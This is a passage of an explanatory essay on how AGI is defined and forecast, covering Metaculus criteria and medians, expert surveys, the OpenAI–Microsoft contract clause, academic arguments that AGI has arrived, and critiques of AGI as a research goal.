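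"Unified" means the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while it builds the car. This excludes a collection of specialist programs put together to pass these tests.

The questions also compare AI with different people. The weakly general conditions are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, although by definition only about a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile on the SAT. The general conditions only have to be achievable by at least some humans. Probably no one person could meet all four, because the exam covers dozens of subjects.

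In a copy of the site's list from 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Forecasters were very uncertain about both. The middle half of the combined forecast ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the first, and from 26 March 2028 to October 2036 for the second. The model car requirement probably explains much of the gap between the medians, since it is the only condition in either list that requires the system to have a body.

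In the same list, forecasters expected superintelligence to arrive 28.1 months after the first weakly general system. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for a machine that can assemble a model car and pass some exams. Medians don't strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people forecast the interval, compared with about 1,900 for the general question. Still, the result suggests that some forecasters may be using their own idea of AGI instead of the published criteria.

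### The medians since 2024

The median forecast for the general question had already moved a long way before 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the 2020 median as about 2070, and by December 2024 the median was 2031. The table starts with the medians Rose Hadshar recorded in 2022 and continues with those from later copies of the Metaculus pages.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general | General | Gap |
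|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 years |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 | About 4 years |
| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | 6 years 2 months |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 5 years 8 months |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |

Both dates moved later during 2025, even though AI systems kept improving. The weakly general median had already moved to April 2027 by September, according to Metaculus. Longterm Wiki recorded that the general median was still April 2033 in February 2026, so nearly all of its recent move to an earlier date happened within eight months.

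Over the year to October 2026, the general median moved two years and seven months earlier, but the weakly general one moved only six weeks. The easier question had less room to move because its date was only two years away at the start. But the length of software tasks that AI could complete grew about tenfold that year. If ability were the main obstacle to meeting the weakly general definition, forecasters would probably have brought the date forward by more than six weeks.

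Its middle range also began a month before the date of the copy, so forecasters gave at least a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. This can be reasonable, because the questions use the date on which a developer first publicly described the successful system, even if the judgement that it met the criteria comes later. Some of the forecasts may also be old ones that users never updated.

### Why the easier question is still open

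The best systems can solve research-level mathematics problems, so they can easily handle SAT mathematics. They write fluently and can operate a computer. The remaining obstacles have more to do with how the criteria are written than with intelligence.

The Turing test is the most serious obstacle. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test) (2023)* called it the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only adversarial one. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, before the question opened, so somebody else would have to organise an equivalent. The test also requires a machine built to pretend to be human. Commercial chatbots usually say they are chatbots. A judge could also identify one by its stern refusal to explain how to make a chemical weapon, or by how quickly it multiplies two ten-digit numbers. A machine would have to hide its usual way of responding and some of its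 abilities to pass, and AI companies have little reason to sell a product that does this.

The SAT condition depends on training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many old exam papers, and they rarely publish a list of what they used. A user discussing *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the forecasting site Manifold bet that every current language model had seen SAT questions and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. The rule made sense in 2020 because it prevented programs from passing by memorising answers, but it now excludes systems that could pass without doing so. According to another user, the market's creator planned to rely on expert consensus instead of the strict criteria, which avoids the problem but brings back the vagueness the criteria were meant to remove.

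*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game from the 1980s that researchers used as a test because the player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. Developers now prefer newer games, so they have little reason to run a model on this one for up to 100 hours and count the rooms. The criteria also limit hours of play but not reading, so it is unclear how to treat a model that has read a guide to the game. Developers seldom report results on Winograd questions any more either. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large set of them, just below the pass mark.

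The requirement for one unified system is probably the easiest to meet today, because a single model can read an exam page, explain its answer and control a game. It would be an obstacle mainly if the model needed a specially built harness to explore the 24 rooms.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question, can resolve without anyone running every test. The three ways to settle it are a demonstration that meets all the criteria, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet them, and a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. But developers can't credibly say that their system meets a rule about training data if they know it doesn't.

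The date of September 2027 is therefore partly a forecast of whether anyone will take the trouble. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that concrete criteria probably make forecast dates earlier, because they narrow AGI to something easier to achieve. That may be true of the general question. A very small play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that the question would resolve because of a system that the market's creator would think absurd to call AGI. All the tests are short, so a machine could pass them and still be unable to hold down a job. But concrete criteria can also make the date later, as the weakly general question shows.

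### Four conditions at once

Both questions require a system to meet every condition, which makes the date later in a way that is easy to underestimate.

Suppose each of four conditions has a 90% chance of being met by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are met is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66$$

If a system that meets one of the four conditions always meets the others, the chance of meeting all four is still 90%. The chance is lowest when no two conditions ever fail together. The four 10% risks then add up to 40%, which leaves a 60% chance.

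To see the effect on a median date, suppose the chance of meeting each condition rises over time like this:

| By the end of | Each condition | All four, if independent | All four, if they come together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 2028 | 70% | 24% | 70% |
| 2029 | 84% | 50% | 84% |
| 2030 | 90% | 66% | 90% |

The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. It is 2027 if the conditions are met at the same time and 2029 if they are independent, even though the forecast for each condition is the same in both cases.

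Real conditions fall somewhere in between. A better language model is likely to do better at both conversation and exams, but assembling a model car also depends on robot hands. The main obstacles to settling the weakly general question exist because nobody is trying to settle it. If one well-funded group tried, it could train a model on suitable data, organise a Turing test and run the game within the same few months.

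A single hard condition can also determine the forecast. Suppose the three tests in the general question that don't need a body were each 99% likely to be passed by some date, and the model car test 50% likely. The chance of passing all four by then would be about 49% if the tests were independent, and at most 50% in any case. Someone who was sure that machines would soon do all office work, but doubtful about robots, should therefore give a late date.

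### Every task and every occupation

Small changes of wording can move a date by much more than three years. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and both ignored jobs such as jury service, for which being human is an advantage in itself.

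| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers' median dates for the task and occupation questions were 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys found similarly large gaps. These gaps are puzzling because an occupation seems to be either a complicated task or a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what occupation would be left.

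Grace and colleagues don't know why. It may be because the people asked about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest case may well give a later date than someone who has only read "every task". Or respondents may have thought that occupations involve more physical work, or forecast when employers would adopt the machines despite the instruction not to. Only the question about tasks also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

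The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which every task would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others for the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The median was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second, even though the definition was the same.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the 69-year gap look more reasonable than it is. In one passage it compares full automation of labour with machines that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey and sets a much lower standard than the one Grace and colleagues used, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A large gap would be unsurprising under the lower standard.

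The survey is now mostly of historical interest. A journal published the paper in October 2025, and in early 2026 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated it as the most recent large expert survey, but the answers date from 2023. The respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, about three years later. The jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since advanced especially fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts also underestimated progress in the 18 months to October 2026, and that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting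 world events, did worse.

In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, forecasts for AGI varied with its definition, even among much the same people. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a follow-up survey, they gave a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace human labour completely or would have an equally profound effect. They gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 the world economy would have grown by more than 15% in a single year. About thirty of them answered the first question and 78 answered the other two, so the comparison isn't exact. But they evidently thought a leading philosopher might declare AGI decades before it transformed the economy.

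### Forecasts that avoid the word

Forecasters can also predict something more specific instead of AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for the scenario "AI 2027", used to focus on what it calls an Automated Coder. AI reaches this point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

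Forecasters still needed a way to measure how close AI was to that point. The group had used METR's time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considered a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline, gave it only a 50% chance of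 happening before 2029.

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% under their most aggressive model.

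Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-up that staff report in their own work gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on data about one company, and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them. METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

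This kind of forecast has advantages. Nobody has to decide whether the system is conscious, whether it can build a model car, or which adult it should resemble. The milestone also matters in its own right, because a company that no longer needed human researchers could speed up the development of everything else. A system with uneven abilities could still qualify, even if it were very bad at cooking.

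But a system that could replace AI researchers wouldn't necessarily be general. It might be a very capable specialist, and its research might not lead to machines with the breadth of human ability. Outsiders would also find it difficult to tell when a company had reached the milestone, because the definition depends on a choice the company will probably never face, since it can keep both its researchers and its AI. The Atari test is easier to verify because anyone can count the rooms a system reaches, although the game is a poor test of general intelligence.

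Lifland and colleagues address breadth with a second milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They avoid the word AGI but still have difficulty saying what a general system must be able to do. "Virtually all" is as open to interpretation as "most" is in OpenAI's Charter, and they also describe the milestone as the automation of all white-collar work, which leaves out physical tasks.

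In the spring, a fairly similar definition produced a much later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that it would happen, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

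The experts' date of 2050, by which they think AGI is as likely as not, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%). Under the same assumption, the experts put the 75% point at 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different people's answers.

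The definitions explain some of the difference from the November forecast. Lifland and colleagues forecast when the system first exists, perhaps inside a laboratory, whereas the panel's system has to be on sale at a reasonable price and recognised by most panellists. But the panel's system only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, which is easier than beating the best expert. The panel also answered in April and May, before the evidence that persuaded Lifland and colleagues appeared. A price limit and a delay before sale are unlikely to account for two decades or more, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. The two groups would still disagree about that if they adopted the same definition.

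## Who has declared AGI, and on what authority

OpenAI and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in what counted as AGI, because from 2019 to 2026 their contract depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it.

### The clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under this clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), adds that OpenAI's board would decide when this had happened. It interprets the clause as a way to protect OpenAI's promise that AGI would benefit all of humanity, since Microsoft could profit from lesser systems but no single company was supposed to own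 AGI.

The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose for this purpose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement contained a more concrete one. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

This is a reasonable business arrangement, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could afford to pay its investors in full, but it has little to do with intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody considers its search engine an AGI. A company that gave away an AGI would make no profit from it. The definition was also imprecise, because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, and two companies can easily disagree about how much money a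 system could make.

OpenAI (2025) announced in October that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. This reduced a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft would lose. However, the announcement did not name the experts or the test they would apply, and they would have nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. The new terms also made a declaration matter less, because Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 at the latest.

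In February 2026 the two companies stated jointly that the contract's definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Two months later they changed the terms again:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
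| Sales through other companies' clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |

OpenAI's April announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI. It describes the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Foley (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

AGI's vagueness probably contributed to the companies' decision to drop it as a legal trigger. Courts can interpret a word like "reasonable" because they have thousands of earlier cases to compare, but there has never been an earlier case of AGI. Even a perfectly clear trigger could have caused trouble, though. If the payments had been due to stop on the day somebody first walked on Mars, everyone would have recognised the day, but until then neither company could have known how much money would change hands.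 OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as an advantage of the new terms, and a fixed date provides that however well one defines AGI.

The companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to renegotiate. Foley points out that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Google and Amazon, so the amendment mostly formalized what it was already doing. Amazon had said in February that it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, which worried some investors, and Microsoft had started working with Anthropic as well. An analyst Foley quotes thought the change might also distract regulators who suspected Microsoft of locking customers in. The Chinese commentary does not infer any motive, for much the same reason.

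So the episode is good evidence that the parties found AGI inconvenient as a trigger, and weaker evidence that no definition could have worked. It also meant that, after April, OpenAI's executives could announce AGI without risking any of these payments.

### The scholarly case that AGI is here

Some researchers argued long before OpenAI released Astra that AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), based their case on the difference between narrow and general systems. The language models of 2023 could discuss any topic people had written about, carry out many kinds of task, use dozens of languages and, in some cases, handle images and sound. Most importantly, they could learn a new task from the user's instructions. For example, a user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters and ask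 for examples, such as "give" and "take".

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. It was slow and unreliable, but historians now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and later machines improved on everything except its generality. They thought a chatbot that invents court cases and makes mistakes in arithmetic can likewise be general.

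The comparison with ENIAC is of limited help. ENIAC could follow almost any program, which its predecessors couldn't, but learning from instructions comes in degrees. A 2023 model could pick up a word game from one sentence, but it couldn't learn an accountant's job from a manual. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that general intelligence needs a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a yes or no, which makes it odd to announce that it has arrived. They also restrict their claim to tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results they can measure, which excludes fixing a roof and comforting a friend.

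Agüera y Arcas still held this view in 2026. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. People can lose their language through brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but Agüera y Arcas thinks language models don't keep language and reasoning separate in this way.

The best-known academic argument appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They start from the common definition of a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Their reasoning is roughly this:

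1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual knows everything or can do every cognitive task, so general intelligence doesn't require this.
3. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
4. Current language models give us stronger evidence of this kind than we demand from people.
5. By the same standard, the models have general intelligence too.

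Chen and colleagues grade the evidence in tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The next tier includes winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. Chen and colleagues think models have reached both tiers. They think it would be unfair to require the highest tier, revolutionary scientific discoveries, because hardly any people make them.

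They also answer a series of objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote:

| Objection | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases, and assert them confidently |
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
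| Models have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered questions |
| Models need far too much data | A chess master who took ten years to train plays as well as one who took a year |
| Models have no model of the world | They need only be able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |

The answer about chess works if intelligence means skill, but anyone who shares Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning will reject it. A person who needed ten years to learn each new job would spend most of her career in training, and few employers would call her equal to a colleague who needed one year.

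Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous, found a problem with the answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues accuse their critics of an "anthropocentric bias", but their own definition refers to what humans can do, and some human tasks arguably involve controlling a body. Chen and colleagues could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did. The answer about goals is harder to repair. Another reader, Will Conner, suggested that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. The Oracle example doesn't refute this, because someone who agrees with Conner would deny that the Oracle was generally intelligent.

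The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to the third step. A shopper can usually tell real fruit at a glance, but she should look more closely if she knows that people make convincing imitations. Similarly, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from a machine than from a person, since we already know a lot about how people work. This is a good reason to test machines harder, but Maudlin goes further and holds that no output could be enough by itself, because Searle and Block's look-up table could produce the same output.

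*Nature* also published a short reply, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that good results on tests don't show that a system is flexible and reliable elsewhere. In one study, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, the people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to reconcile with general intelligence.

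Some of their arguments soon became outdated. They played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly on the grounds that such problems may be unsolved only because few people have tried them. Many people had tried the Navier-Stokes problem, which OpenAI solved later in the year. They also wrote that models struggle with long tasks, which was much less true by November. Their point about confidence has held up better, since Astra mistook failed runs for an important discovery when Epoch AI tested it.

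The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The slip matters because a machine might show intelligence in every subject and still not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, which requires the ability to take over most human jobs.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era."

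Brockman was more cautious about the details. According to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Later that month, Brockman told the investment firm a16z in an interview that humanity had entered the age of AGI, repeating his earlier claim, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026).

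Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this is a claim about history, not a measurement. The smartphone era began with phones that lacked most of what today's phones can do, and people could date its beginning only afterwards. Such a claim may turn out to be right, but nobody can check it now.

Brockman's colleagues gave different answers. The Chinese commentary reports that a week earlier Sam Altman had told *Time* magazine that OpenAI was not quite there, but would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. At about the same time Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said OpenAI was 80% of the way there. The three men presumably knew much the same things about OpenAI's models, so their differences probably come more from what they meant by AGI.

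Altman has never used the term AGI very consistently. In 2023 he announced, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then retracted the claim within hours (Marcus, 2023, *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*). Around the time of Astra's release, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had also declared AGI in March, when he claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. In August he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which is odd because general intelligence shouldn't be limited to certain tasks. His September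 post also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon be running. Huang could be right, but he has an interest in selling chips, so his word adds little to the evidence. The Chinese commentary describes an AI that ran a much smaller business, a shop in San Francisco. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months.

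### What the critics dispute

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Astra could still be an AGI, since a machine can match people without surpassing them. Goertzel's more relevant objection is that people can do things Astra can't, because he finds that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, whereas today's models need most of the internet.

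In Australia, Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions, asking why economic value should decide what counts as general intelligence when that value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. In her view Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by, though that reason supports only withholding a verdict.

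These people are arguing about several different things:

| Question | What it concerns | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Astra fail at things an eight-year-old can do? | Ability | Look for such things |
| Is Astra creative? | Ability, but also the meaning of "creative" | Agree on a test, then run it |
| Is a system that needs the whole internet to learn an AGI? | Definition | Choose whether learning efficiency counts |
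| Must an AGI have a body, or its own goals? | Definition | Choose whether they count |
| Is OpenAI's opinion enough? | Who may decide | Find a judge whom both sides accept |

Only the first two questions need more testing. Bach could accept all of Astra's scores without changing his mind, while Walsh would presumably change his if a long search found nothing that children do better.

Other fields have institutions that settle definitions. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. The vote revealed nothing new about Pluto, and some astronomers still dislike the result, but textbooks changed because most astronomers accept the Union's authority. No organisation has this role for AGI. The expert panel in Microsoft's contract might have been a small step towards one, though its verdict would have bound only two companies. Governments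 don't have this role either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and doesn't approve models for release, and that Europe has no check before release.

The Chinese commentary objects that the people who define AGI are also trying to build it, so they set the standard for judging their own work. It also argues that if AGI had arrived, the dispute would be over. This doesn't follow, because people can still disagree about the definition however capable the machines become. Astronomers, for example, went on arguing about whether Pluto is a planet after a spacecraft had photographed it up close.

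### Who has moved the goalposts?

Defenders of AI often complain that sceptics define intelligence as whatever machines can't yet do. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) takes this complaint as its title and recounts many people saying that their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. Musser agrees that the field used to redraw the line after each advance to keep people and machines on opposite sides.

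To show that someone has moved the goalposts, one has to find the same person using a stricter standard after a result than before it, without a good reason for the change. The accusation fits several prominent sceptics poorly. Marcus and Brundage proposed their ten tasks before Astra came out. ARC Prize warned in advance that a perfect score on its games wouldn't prove AGI, so its plan for a harder benchmark, which Bauschard says will concern the invention of new ideas, is consistent with its earlier position. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss the Turing test with an objection that philosophers made decades before any machine passed it.

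The standard that sceptics set for AGI can still rise over time even if no individual sceptic changes their mind. For example, one sceptic might accept AGI when a machine can hold a conversation, another when it passes a medical exam, and a third when it does a month of office work unaided. As machines passed the first two tests, the first two sceptics would stop objecting. A journalist who looked for a sceptic after each test would therefore find one with a stricter standard than the last.

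Some standards are too high for a definition of AGI based on ordinary people, and sceptics aren't the only ones who propose them. Demis Hassabis, who runs an AI company, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. Chen and colleagues are right that almost every human would fail this test.

The opposite charge, that companies lower the standard, fits OpenAI fairly well. Astra's results on freelance projects and in Epoch AI's workplace tests fell well short of the standard in OpenAI's Charter. Brockman spoke of AGI anyway, and when a reporter pressed him, he offered a spiritual concept instead of the Charter's test. That standard is looser, and he adopted it after the results were known. But he was giving a personal opinion, and neither Altman nor Mark Chen had gone as far.

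The charge of moving the goalposts is less fair to the scholars. The 2023 podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* made it against Agüera y Arcas, but he has used the same low threshold ever since. Chen and colleagues chose a common and demanding definition. Their critics can reasonably say that exams and conversations are poor evidence that a machine meets it, but that doesn't mean they moved the goalposts.

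Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim more broadly that AGI originally meant robust competence in a wide range of environments and that later economic definitions weakened that standard. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 paper for the original meaning. But that paper defined intelligence without setting a threshold, and Gubrud's definition, from ten years earlier, was already about taking over human work. The early definitions differed too much to amount to one original standard. Astra still does poorly by several of them. It can't run a mine, as Gubrud's machines were supposed to, and nobody has shown that it has the worries and feelings that Pennachin and Goertzel wanted.

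## Whether a disputed goal should guide research, and what could replace it

Researchers can make progress towards a poorly defined goal, so the dispute over whether AGI has arrived doesn't by itself show that they should stop pursuing it. The fullest case for stopping is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

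### Six traps

In the trap called the illusion of consensus, people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner imagines three people who believe they are discussing one idea. The first uses "AGI" to mean o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, with some tools attached. The second means an AI that could run civilisation without people, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain. All three could vote to build AGI while wanting different systems.

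Generality debt is named after technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. A developer who promises a system for everything can put off deciding what it is for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by generality, such as handling many tasks, accepting many kinds of data, or coping with tasks unlike the training data. An engineer can test a lift by loading it beyond its rated weight, but a product advertised for all conditions has no defined normal conditions to test it under. The hospital or school that buys the system must then decide which tasks matter and how safely the system must do them.

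Vague goals also encourage bad science, because researchers can decide what their results show after seeing them. Suppose a team tries a model on twenty tasks, finds that it does well on three, and writes a paper as though the team had predicted those three successes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think much machine learning research presents exploration as confirmation like this. They also mention a paper that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination", a word that suggests a human faculty nobody had tested for.

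The trap of presuming value-neutrality is treating a choice about what is worthwhile as purely technical. Doctors can measure blood pressure, but calling a reading unhealthy involves a judgement about what people should want from their bodies. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give what seems a weak example, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. That formula involves choices, such as giving simple environments more weight, but they don't seem political. OpenAI's Charter is a better example because its definition of AGI leaves out unpaid work, which is a judgement about what matters.

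In a goal lottery, luck or incentives decide which goals people adopt. Luck helped a method that worked when neural networks returned to favour in the 2010s, partly because chips good at parallel arithmetic happened to be widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry more about benchmarks, because a top score brings a laboratory publicity and money even when it is a poor measure of how useful the system is.

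The last trap, normalised exclusion, is that the people AI affects and experts from other fields have little say in its goals. For example, image recognition software from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and this was still happening more than eight years after the problem became known. The cost of computing excludes still more people, since even leading universities have only a fraction of the chips that big companies have.

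Most of these problems are older than the current enthusiasm for AGI and would continue if people stopped using the term. Laboratories would chase benchmark scores whatever they called their goal, and the image software wasn't an attempt at AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite plenty of evidence that AI research has these problems, but much less evidence that pursuing AGI makes them worse. Someone could test this by comparing whether results from research groups that aim at AGI hold up as well as results from similar groups that don't.

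"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms, that the field pursue many goals and methods at once, and that more communities and disciplines help choose the goals. Funders could, for instance, spread computing power across several approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI.

One alternative is to keep the goal and define it better. Morris and colleagues tried this with their levels of AGI, which they hoped would give people a common language for comparing models and assessing risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such efforts might avoid some of the traps, but they still want to drop the goal, because the term has attracted so many hopes and fears that a careful definition can't control how people understand it. The September 2026 announcements by the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia support them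 on this point. Neither man mentioned a level or a test, although the levels had been public for almost three years.

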